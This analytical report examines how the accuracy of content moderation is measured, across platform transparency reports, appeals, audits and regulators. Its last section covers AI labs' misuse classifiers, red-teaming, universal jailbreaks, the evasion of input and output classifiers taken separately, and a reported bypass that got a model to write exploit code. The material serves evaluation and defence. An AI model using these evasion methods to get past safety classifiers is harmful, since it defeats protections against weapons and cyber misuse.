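One company's precision figures can also differ between reports. In their DSA filings, Facebook and Instagram reported 96% and 97% for automated moderation in the EU in the second half of 2025. Their worldwide figures for the third quarter, given earlier, were a little over 90% and 87%. The gap may exist because automated removals are more reliable than the rest, since platforms tend to automate the clearest cases, or because Meta's systems work better in Europe. A reader who saw only the DSA filing would think Facebook made less than half as many mistakes per removal as the worldwide figure suggests.

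A change of measure can also look like a change in performance. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous half-year. The next report gave a precision of 97.6%, so the apparent error rate tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. Over the same period, TikTok's reported removals rose from about 27.8 million to 112 million. Its systems may have become less accurate as they removed more. But this was also the first report to use the new template, and TikTok may have switched from measuring errors through appeals to checking for them more directly, which could have revealed more mistakes even if the true error rate had not risen.

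A precision of 97.6% still leaves many mistakes. If automated systems made 93.8% of the 112 million removals and were wrong about 2.4% of the time, they wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. The number of moderators TikTok reports for the EU has fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, which leaves fewer people to check automated decisions.

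### Why appeals understate mistakes

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and win 60% of those appeals. They also appeal 1% of the correct removals and lose all of those appeals.

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Successful appeals | 3,000 | 0 |

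If the platform counts only successful appeals as mistakes, its measured error rate is 3,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.3%, and it can advertise an accuracy of 99.7%. The true error rate is 10%, since the platform's count leaves out 95,000 wronged users who never appealed and another 2,000 who appealed but lost.

The appeal reversal rate doesn't match the true error rate either. It is 3,000 / 14,000, or 21%, which is about twice as high. If 2% of the rule-breakers appealed instead of 1%, the reversal rate would fall to 13%, even though the platform had made the same mistakes.

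A platform could also lower its appeal-based error rate by making appeals harder. If only 1% of wronged users appealed and the same share won, the rate would drop from 0.3% to 0.06%. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) includes a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. If that is right, low appeal numbers on those services are poor evidence of good decisions.

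The two appeal-based measures diverged during the late-2024 surge in Meta's nudity removals described earlier. The reversal rate more than doubled, which looks alarming, but successful appeals as a share of removals rose much less, and may have barely changed, because removals also roughly doubled. Meta would have had to label random samples of removals from before and after the surge to find out whether the share of wrong removals rose.

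Davy compares the unseen mistakes to the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes that are missing from official statistics because nobody reports them. Criminologists have to estimate that figure with surveys. Platforms are in a much better position because they have a record of every removal and can sample from it at any time.

In 2019 an independent panel of experts that Facebook had commissioned asked the company to publish precision and recall for both automated and human decisions. The panel also asked for reversal rates, but warned against using them as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate precision and recall metrics, although it already used such metrics internally.

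Expert labellers disagree about some cases, as described earlier, but a platform can report how many are ambiguous instead of withholding the whole figure. If experts found 900 of 1,000 sampled removals correct, 40 wrong and 60 too ambiguous to call, the platform could publish a precision of 90–96%. Meta began publishing worldwide precision in 2025, six years after the panel's request, and its DSA filings now include recall for the EU.

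### Out-of-court disputes

Users in the EU who lose an internal appeal, or who disagree with a platform's decision to leave reported content up, can take the case to a certified dispute body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies had reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

A dispute body can overturn half of the decisions it reviews even when the platform gets far fewer of its decisions wrong. People who were treated unfairly have more reason to keep appealing, so wrong decisions are overrepresented at every stage. In the appeals example, 2,000 wronged users and 9,000 rule-breakers lost their internal appeals. If 10% of the wronged users and 2% of the rule-breakers went to a dispute body that always decided correctly, it would receive 200 justified complaints and 180 unjustified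 ones. It would overturn 53% of the decisions it reviewed, although only 10% of the platform's removals were wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe received over 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, about half within its remit. It disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases about removed content and 63% of cases about content left up. In cases about reported hate speech that stayed up, the centre thought TikTok should have removed the content 83% of the time, Instagram 74%, Facebook 61% and YouTube 58%.

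The hate speech figures depend heavily on who complained, so they are not a reliable ranking of the platforms. Civil society organisations brought over 1,000 of the more than 1,400 hate speech cases decided. These organisations know the rules and probably pick strong cases. If they picked stronger cases against TikTok than against YouTube, TikTok would look worse even if it moderated equally well. The cases can still reveal specific faults, such as a kind of slur that a platform repeatedly fails to recognise, and the centre says it now sees recurring patterns.

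Platforms also affect which cases the centre can judge. It saw the disputed content in just under 3,000 of more than 10,000 decisions. In the rest, the platform didn't provide the content, so the user won by default. Counting those defaults would raise the overturn rate from 59% to about 88%, but most of the increase would reflect the platforms' failure to cooperate rather than their moderation.

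Account suspensions are the extreme case, because Meta provided the necessary content for fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible complaints about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, so users won nearly all of these disputes by default. When the centre could examine the evidence, it sided with the user only about a third of the time. That may mean most suspensions are justified, or that Meta provided evidence mainly in cases it expected to win.

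The centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had followed its decision on a hate speech complaint from a civil society organisation.

### Checking the reports against the decision database

The DSA also requires platforms to submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict content or an account. These records should add up to the totals in the transparency reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new template makes it possible to check this at scale, because both sources now use the same categories.

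Trujillo and colleagues did so with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative against content or accounts that broke its rules.

| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
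| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

For actions that followed users' reports of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch is in the opposite direction, with about 1.8 million in the database and fewer than 3,000 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two sets of figures. Their ratings of X fit this explanation, since they gave its transparency report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, the same as Meta's, but gave its database records only 1 out of 5.

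The mismatches make the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because the number of mistakes depends on both the error rate and the number of actions. If 2.4% of TikTok's own-initiative actions were wrong, it would have made 6.2 million mistakes based on the action count in its report, or 4.1 million based on the count in the database.

The two sources also differ on which decisions were automated. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reports that automated systems alone took most of its actions, but 99% of its statements describe only partly automated decisions about content that no automated system had detected. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions Pinterest's precision figure covers.

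Earlier reports had similar problems. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, added up Instagram's removals by category in its first four DSA reports. In the first report, the listed categories didn't account for 71.4 million of the 76.3 million total removals, or 94%. The total explicitly includes "other violations", so the gap isn't necessarily an arithmetic error. By the fourth report, it had shrunk to about 148,000 removals, or 2%.

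The new template hasn't solved this either. The Danish centre found that 91% of Snapchat's own-initiative decisions, 70% of Facebook's and 49% of Instagram's were in unclear "other" categories in the second half of 2025. Across the eight platforms, about 240 million decisions were in such categories. Precision may vary a lot between spam and hate speech, so a single figure for a category that mixes them is a poor guide to either.

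Even perfect agreement between the two sources wouldn't show that the decisions were right, because platforms write both. The database describes decisions but doesn't include the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether a removed post broke a rule. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers would compare the statements with the original posts. They can request access to that data under Article 40 of the DSA.

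Tessa and colleagues suggest using AI to classify the posts because there are so many. That would bring back the problem of the judge, since the checking model might share the platform's mistakes. Measuring precision doesn't require classifying every post. If trained people labelled 1,000 randomly chosen automated removals under TikTok's policy and found 976 correct, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Checking recall would take far more labels, for the reasons given earlier.

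## What outside auditors and regulators test

The DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Each platform hires its own auditor and, as Google (2025) notes, pays for the audit. Automated moderation is only a small part of the audit, which covers obligations ranging from contact forms to advertising archives. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

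Auditors give these opinions with "reasonable assurance". Under the EU's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, this means a high but not absolute level of confidence that the audit hasn't missed any misstatements. It isn't a statistical confidence level. An auditor can be reasonably sure that a platform published an error rate without knowing whether the rate is accurate.

### Checking controls, sums and labels

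Suppose a platform samples 1,000 automated removals, its labellers judge 950 of them correct, and it reports a precision of 95%. An auditor could test the controls, for example by checking that the platform has a written procedure and that staff followed it. The auditor could also recompute the percentage from the stored labels, which would reveal a software bug or an invented figure. But if the labellers misread an exception in the policy and wrongly approved 50 of those 950 removals, the platform would pass both checks. To discover that precision was really 90%, the auditor would need trained people to label the posts again without seeing the original labels.

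For precision, this takes little work. Relabelling 400 random removals would be enough to reject the platform's 95%.

Prevalence is harder to check. Suppose the platform labelled 100,000 randomly sampled views and found 75 violations, a prevalence of 0.075%. An auditor could easily relabel the 75. But even if the auditor also relabelled 3,000 of the views labelled harmless and found no violations, the labellers could still have missed violations in up to 0.1% of all the views they labelled harmless. True prevalence could be 0.175%, more than twice the reported figure. Choosing more views with high risk scores, as Pinterest does, would make the check more efficient.

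### EY's assessment of Meta

Before the DSA required audits, Meta hired the accounting firm EY to audit its Facebook and Instagram enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). The audit covered five metrics: prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the proactive rate, appeals, and restored content. EY concluded that the company had calculated them correctly "in all material respects" and that Meta's internal controls were suitable.

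Sarang says in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. Meta gave EY access to dozens of employees, including data scientists and engineers. One control required Meta to compute its metrics at least twice, using separate scripts. If the results differ by more than 0.1%, staff investigate before publication, according to Meta (2022).

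EY's assessment shows that Meta added up its labels properly, but EY didn't test whether the labels were right. Its opinion expressly gives no assurance about Meta's policies or its "identifying, labeling, or actioning of violating content". EY also didn't check an appendix in which Meta describes how people label its prevalence sample.

According to figures that EY approved, Instagram acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content that quarter and restored 2.5 million, some of which it may have removed earlier. Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had treated as spam, although users had appealed only 21,600 such decisions. Meta must have found nearly all of those mistakes in some other way, or changed its mind about a large batch of posts. Recalculating the totals can't show why Meta restored so much content, or how many wrongful removals it never reversed.

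The assessment was still useful, because outsiders had previously had to trust Meta's arithmetic as well as its judgement. Sarang wrote that "no company should grade its own homework", and Bejar later made the same complaint about Meta. Meta continued to assess the correctness of its own labels.

### BDO's audit of X

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. It lists the steps the auditor took for each obligation, so readers can see what a "positive" opinion is based on. It also makes X responsible for interpreting the law's requirements and for "developing benchmarks" where needed, and BDO then tests X against these benchmarks.

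The obligation closest to moderation accuracy is Article 14.4, which requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. The audit defines that as enforcement "in accordance with X's policies". The two steps BDO lists are interviewing X about its enforcement and checking X's published rules and terms of service for suitable language. It lists no sample of posts, removals or appeals. The opinion is "positive", but those two steps could not have shown that X's classifiers were removing the wrong posts.

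Article 15.1 requires X to publish, among other things, indicators of accuracy and error for its automated moderation. BDO quotes the article in full and lists eleven steps: one interview and ten inspections of X's website and transparency report. The inspections confirmed, for example, that the report gave the number of complaints, the median time to decide them and information about the use of automated tools. None of the steps mentions accuracy or error rates. BDO may have checked for them without saying so, but its "positive" opinion on Article 15.1 is not evidence that X's figures were correct.

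Another opinion, on Article 14.1, is inconsistent. The article requires a platform's terms to explain its moderation, including algorithmic decisions. BDO calls its opinion "positive" but writes in the next sentence that X "partially complied". BDO makes no recommendation. The EU rules, as reproduced by Eurlexa, reserve "positive" for a provider that has complied. This may be a drafting error, but readers can't tell which conclusion BDO meant.

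BDO reported on 75 requirements and gave a "positive" or "positive with comments" opinion based on full testing for only 51. For 14 others, X had reported no relevant events during the period, so BDO assessed the design of X's processes but not whether they worked. One of these 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. BDO could have tested X's claim by sampling illegal posts that X had removed and checking how many came from the same accounts.

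The European Commission was investigating X over the remaining ten requirements, including those on risk assessment and handling reports of illegal content. BDO said it couldn't obtain enough evidence to give an opinion on them. This made its overall opinion "negative", although it had found no violation.

Auditors can reach conclusions about obligations that regulators are still investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) points out that X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, made unfavourable findings on obligations the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which DSA Observatory sees as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but a platform that hires and pays its auditor can always look for a more lenient one. If a regulator assigned auditors, or had a second firm repeat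 a few tests, outsiders could better tell whether a platform had improved or just changed to a more lenient auditor.

### The wider pattern

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG is an audit firm, so it has an interest in presenting such audits as worthwhile, but readers can check its counts against the published reports.

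| Opinions on individual obligations | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages leave out obligations on which auditors couldn't reach an opinion, often because of a Commission investigation. Four platforms were also new to the audits in 2025. The improvement is therefore probably smaller, or at least less certain, than it appears in the table.

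The overall opinions are even less informative, because one "negative" on any obligation makes the overall opinion negative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors responded to the Commission's investigations by withholding an overall opinion, whereas BDO had given X a negative one.

Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, got a fully positive result, and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions. This doesn't show that Stripchat is safer, because the auditors of these two sites gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article. If Wikipedia failed one of six obligations in an article, KPMG would have counted six negative opinions.

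Depending on the obligation, auditors tested controls, examined the underlying records directly, or did both, and some didn't consistently report which. Booking.com's auditor relied mainly on direct examination. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, never considered the controls good enough to rely on alone. On Article 14.4, KPMG found that all the platforms enforced their rules properly, but says that this finding rested mostly on processes and controls examined under other articles. That is much weaker evidence than checking a new sample of decisions.

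Most of the failures in moderation concerned notices and deadlines. The worst result was for Article 16.5, on which auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative opinion. It requires a platform to promptly tell people who report content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. A platform could fix this problem by sending better notices, without changing its classifiers' error rate.

### What the audits have achieved

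According to KPMG, some auditors looked for error rates and found that some transparency reports lacked accuracy indicators for automated moderation. Some of the largest platforms hadn't broken these indicators down by language, as Article 42 requires. The auditors also found published figures that didn't match the platforms' internal data, and calculation methods that nobody had documented or checked.

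The auditors didn't relabel any posts, but their findings still matter because nobody can check a precision figure until the company writes down which decisions it covers and how it chose the sample. One finding may also help explain the mismatches described earlier between transparency reports and the EU's public database. At some platforms, controls covered only part of the process that sends decisions to the database, so it received some decisions twice and others not at all. Outsiders can see that the totals disagree, but finding out why usually takes an auditor with access to internal systems.

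Article 42.2 requires the largest platforms to publish additional transparency data, and the share of negative audit opinions on it fell from about 31% to 14% in a year. Pressure from auditors probably contributed. But KPMG also found little evidence that the platforms' fixes to their moderation processes work in the long run, and *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a law journal article on 19 audit reports, found significant problems in how auditors verify transparency data.

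The platforms first published precision and recall under the common EU template in February 2026, after the period that BDO examined. The audits published in late 2026 are therefore the first in which auditors could test those figures, for example by checking what YouTube's recall of 0.15% means. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the new documents in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, when some of the audits were still unpublished. They warn that the risk reports and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for instance, says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it is unclear how many AI-generated videos it missed.

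In its 2026 audit of Pornhub, FTI went beyond checking paperwork. Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI was judging whether a safeguard was adequate, not how accurate a classifier was, but auditors could judge moderation decisions just as independently. Audits don't always lead to changes, though, as Pornhub had received the same rating a year earlier and still didn't introduce the checks.

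### Britain's accuracy standards

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a technology's accuracy can determine whether the regulator, Ofcom, may require it. Before Ofcom recommends automated detection in its codes of practice, it must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is.

In 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms use automated tools against several kinds of harm, including fraud. Its draft guidance discussed false positives and false negatives, but SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) questioned whether the proposals were based on principles or just vague. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom dropped the fraud measure, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect images of child sexual abuse. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will have to look for these images in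 public posts, including images that nobody has identified before.

These rules aren't in force yet. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom submitted the drafts, including a new code on detecting unknown content, to the government the same day. They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. For abuse material, the order can cover private messages. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) describes how this would work. The developer answers questions about technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintenance. Each answer gets 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for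 evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for evidence that is missing or appears misleading.

The points for each objective are converted to a score out of 100. To pass, a tool needs at least 80 for performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, and 60 both in each of the four areas and overall. If the performance metrics objective had five questions, a developer could pass it with four excellent answers and one zero. For another five-question objective, such as test data quality, two excellent answers and three zeros would be enough if good answers elsewhere raised the area's score to 60. A developer whose evidence had notable limitations throughout would score 20 and fail.

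The draft requires developers to measure the false positive rate but doesn't set a maximum, so a score of 80 means that the assessors were satisfied with most of the evidence about the tool's performance, not that the tool is right 80% of the time. The lack of a maximum matters most for private messages, because a tool that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless images would raise a million false alarms for every billion harmless images it scanned.

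A reasonable objection to a fixed maximum false positive rate is that a developer could meet it by choosing easy images, since the same classifier can have very different rates on different test sets, as the benchmark results showed. An independent test on images the developer had never seen would prevent this. But Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of an audit of the evidence, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Independent testing would be difficult because few organisations can legally hold images of child abuse, but an authorised body could run the tools on its own collection and publish only the error rates. Without independent testing, the accreditation will depend heavily on tests that developers design and run.

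The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) came out in September, so the standards now apply. By mid-November Ofcom hadn't announced that any tool had met them.

Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* covers hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. It suggests that people should review a larger share of matches if a platform has tuned the matching to favour recall, or if nobody has verified the hashes. A platform with good reason to trust its matches may need less review, especially if waiting for a reviewer would leave an image online for longer. This approach is more useful than a single accuracy target because it accounts for what happens after a match. It also addresses the kind of mistake Meta made with the Colombian cartoon.

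### Error rates for scanning private messages

The EU has asked for error rates more directly. Its temporary rules from 2021 required companies that voluntarily scanned private messages for child sexual abuse material to report the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. In its 2023 review, the European Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to determine whether the scanning was proportionate.

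As with Meta's removals, an error rate means little unless every company uses the same denominator. If a company scans a billion images and flags 10,000, of which 500 are harmless, its error rate is 5% of flagged images or 0.00005% of scanned ones. Regulators could avoid this by requiring companies to have people check a random sample of flagged images, and to report the number scanned, the number flagged and the share of the sample that was wrongly flagged.

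## How AI labs test the misuse classifiers on frontier models

Conversations with an AI model are private too, and real attempts to get help with a weapon are probably far rarer than nudity on Facebook. AI labs can easily count what their classifiers block, but it's very hard to find out what the classifiers miss. They therefore rely heavily on red-teaming, which means paying or asking people to try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses.

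### How the safeguard works

Anthropic's researchers describe and test four versions of their safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. The classifiers are named after their "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block, similar to a platform's policy. The rules in this paper cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples based on those rules.

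In the final version, a probe reads the AI model's internal activations while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from a small Claude model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores:

combined score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe's score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in favour of harm and the classifier's to 9 to 1 against, the combined odds are about 1.25 to 1, or a 55% chance of harm. The system refuses if the combined score exceeds a final threshold. The probe also averages its score over recent words, so a single alarming word is less likely to cut off a harmless answer.

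Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Attackers got past it with exchanges in which neither the request nor the reply looked harmful by itself, so the newer classifiers evaluate the two together. Such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that do less damage to the answers.

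OpenAI also checks for biological misuse in two tiers, but its first tier is a topic filter. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and a second one that takes more compute runs only when necessary. Labellers can agree on whether a question is about biology much more easily than on whether it is dangerous, so a topic filter should be easier to test. However, it will also send many homework and medical questions to the second classifier. Google's probe, described earlier, uses two thresholds to decide the clearest harmful and harmless cases on its own.

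As in LinkedIn's chain of models, the first stage limits how much the whole system can catch. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, but a lab that tested only the second stage would report 90%.

### Thresholds and flag rates

For most of its comparisons, Anthropic set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Very few of the people in those conversations were probably building weapons, so this gives the classifiers roughly the same false positive rate and lets the researchers compare how many attacks each one stops.

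The first two-stage version needed a separate threshold rule for each classifier. The second classifier, used alone, flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The first had a much lower threshold, chosen to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which is acceptable because a false positive in the first stage only uses some extra computing power.

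Anthropic tested the final version in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received.

Anthropic compares the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the 2025 system, a reduction of almost 87%. But when the researchers rebuilt the older two-classifier design for this study, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, and the final version's rate is about a third lower. The rest of the improvement must have other causes, such as different training, thresholds or traffic. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

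| Version | Flag rate on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt older design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
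| Final version, with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that discoveries are independent.

A flag rate measures how often the safeguard refuses users' queries. Suppose that 10 of the 10 million queries were real attempts to build a weapon. The flag rate would have been 0.05% whether the system caught all ten or none of them. Even if it caught all ten, 4,990 of the 5,000 refusals would have been false positives, a precision of 0.2%.

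### What red-teaming measures

The red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight target questions about these weapons. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question and graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that succeeded on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

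The vulnerability rate is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query the red-teamers sent. The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the final version were as weak as the rebuilt older design, the red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. So the final version is probably stronger than the older design, but the evidence is weak. These counts provide almost no evidence that it is stronger than the two versions in between.

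The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because a red-teamer may send hundreds of variations on one idea. Attempts with no chance of working also lower the rate, so a script that repeated a failed method overnight would have made the safeguard look better. The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute. The bounty rules, some of the questions and the AI model behind the safeguard also changed between versions.

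The time red-teamers take to discover an attack is meant to show how much effort it requires. They took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the final version. In the rebuilt older design, they found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours, by their own estimates. The single universal jailbreak against the version with one classifier took 100 hours to find. These times exclude red-teamers who gave up, so they make attacks look easier than they were for the group as a whole. But a later attacker who gets the method from someone else doesn't have to spend time discovering it.

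The results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the programme did, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version, but that could also be because of who tested it.

None of these numbers measures recall on real misuse, which would require knowing how many dangerous exchanges took place and how many the classifiers caught. The closest thing in the paper is a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks the researchers hadn't used for training. The best probe missed about 1.4% of these known attacks, but people who can try new ones against the live system will succeed more often. The researchers say the test may also understate how often attacks succeed, because it counts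 an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, even if the model has already written something harmful.

They also used this test set to choose each classifier's weight in a combination, which usually inflates results. The effect is probably small here, because equal weights worked nearly as well as the best ones for the probe and the small Claude classifier.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

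When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it applied similar classifiers to much broader subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's outputs). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also lists a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier AI models. The classifiers sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

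Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the earlier study, which counted queries rather than sessions. If each query had a 0.5% chance of triggering a classifier, 4.9% of ten-query sessions would be affected. At 0.05% per query, about 0.5% would be. Rates can also differ greatly between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, Anthropic's term for the switch to a weaker model, while a biologist might see one in nearly every session. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card in thezvi's newsletter, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

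Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers' safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than in any previous launch. This margin consists of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic also expects it to limit the harm from weak jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly further than they should would reach only routine security work, for example. This works only if jailbreaks tend to get attackers only a little further, and Anthropic acknowledges that some could instead unlock a specific harmful behaviour or a whole class of them.

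In July, Anthropic published the policy behind the cybersecurity classifiers, which has four tiers:

| Tier | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow, apart from mistakes |

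Precision depends on whether blocking the third tier counts as correct. Suppose that out of 100 blocked requests, 20 belong to the first two tiers, 50 to the third and 30 to the fourth. Precision is 20% if only the first two tiers should be blocked, and 70% if the third should be too. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier isn't meant to block. That definition could leave out much of the safety margin, even though blocking a security researcher's harmless scan hinders their work whether or not Anthropic intended the block.

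Some of the correct labels will also change over time, so a test set labelled in July could be partly wrong by December. Anthropic wants to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models couldn't easily find. When a competitor releases a better model, some of these searches will move from the second tier to the third, even though the requests are the same.

### The evidence at launch

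Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The attempts covered 41 flaws, each tried five times in each of two settings. The safeguards took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, so high recall per attempt doesn't mean they stopped the work immediately. The early turns may have been little use to an attacker, since Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its offensive cyber tests. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests.

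Anthropic tested its safeguards against people trying to break them by running a bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The outside organisations that Anthropic hired hadn't found one for long tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. That progress may be the most informative result of the launch tests, because it suggests that a skilled team with more time could succeed. Anthropic says that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

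One outside partner also sent harmful cyber requests directly, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. A safeguard should pass that test, since its developers can train on anything public, but passing is weak evidence of how it would handle techniques that aren't public yet.

### The June bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

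The classifier was supposed to block these requests and didn't, so they were still misses under the policy, even though the argument about harm is reasonable. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. That figure is recall on the technique the new classifier was trained to catch, and recall might be much lower on a variation.

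Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but doesn't say how many more. The extra false positives could easily outnumber the blocked attacks. If users made 10 million routine coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flagged another 0.1% of them, 10,000 more requests a day would go to a weaker model.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This outside confirmation is useful, but readers have only Anthropic's account of the verdict, without the number of attempts or the success rate.

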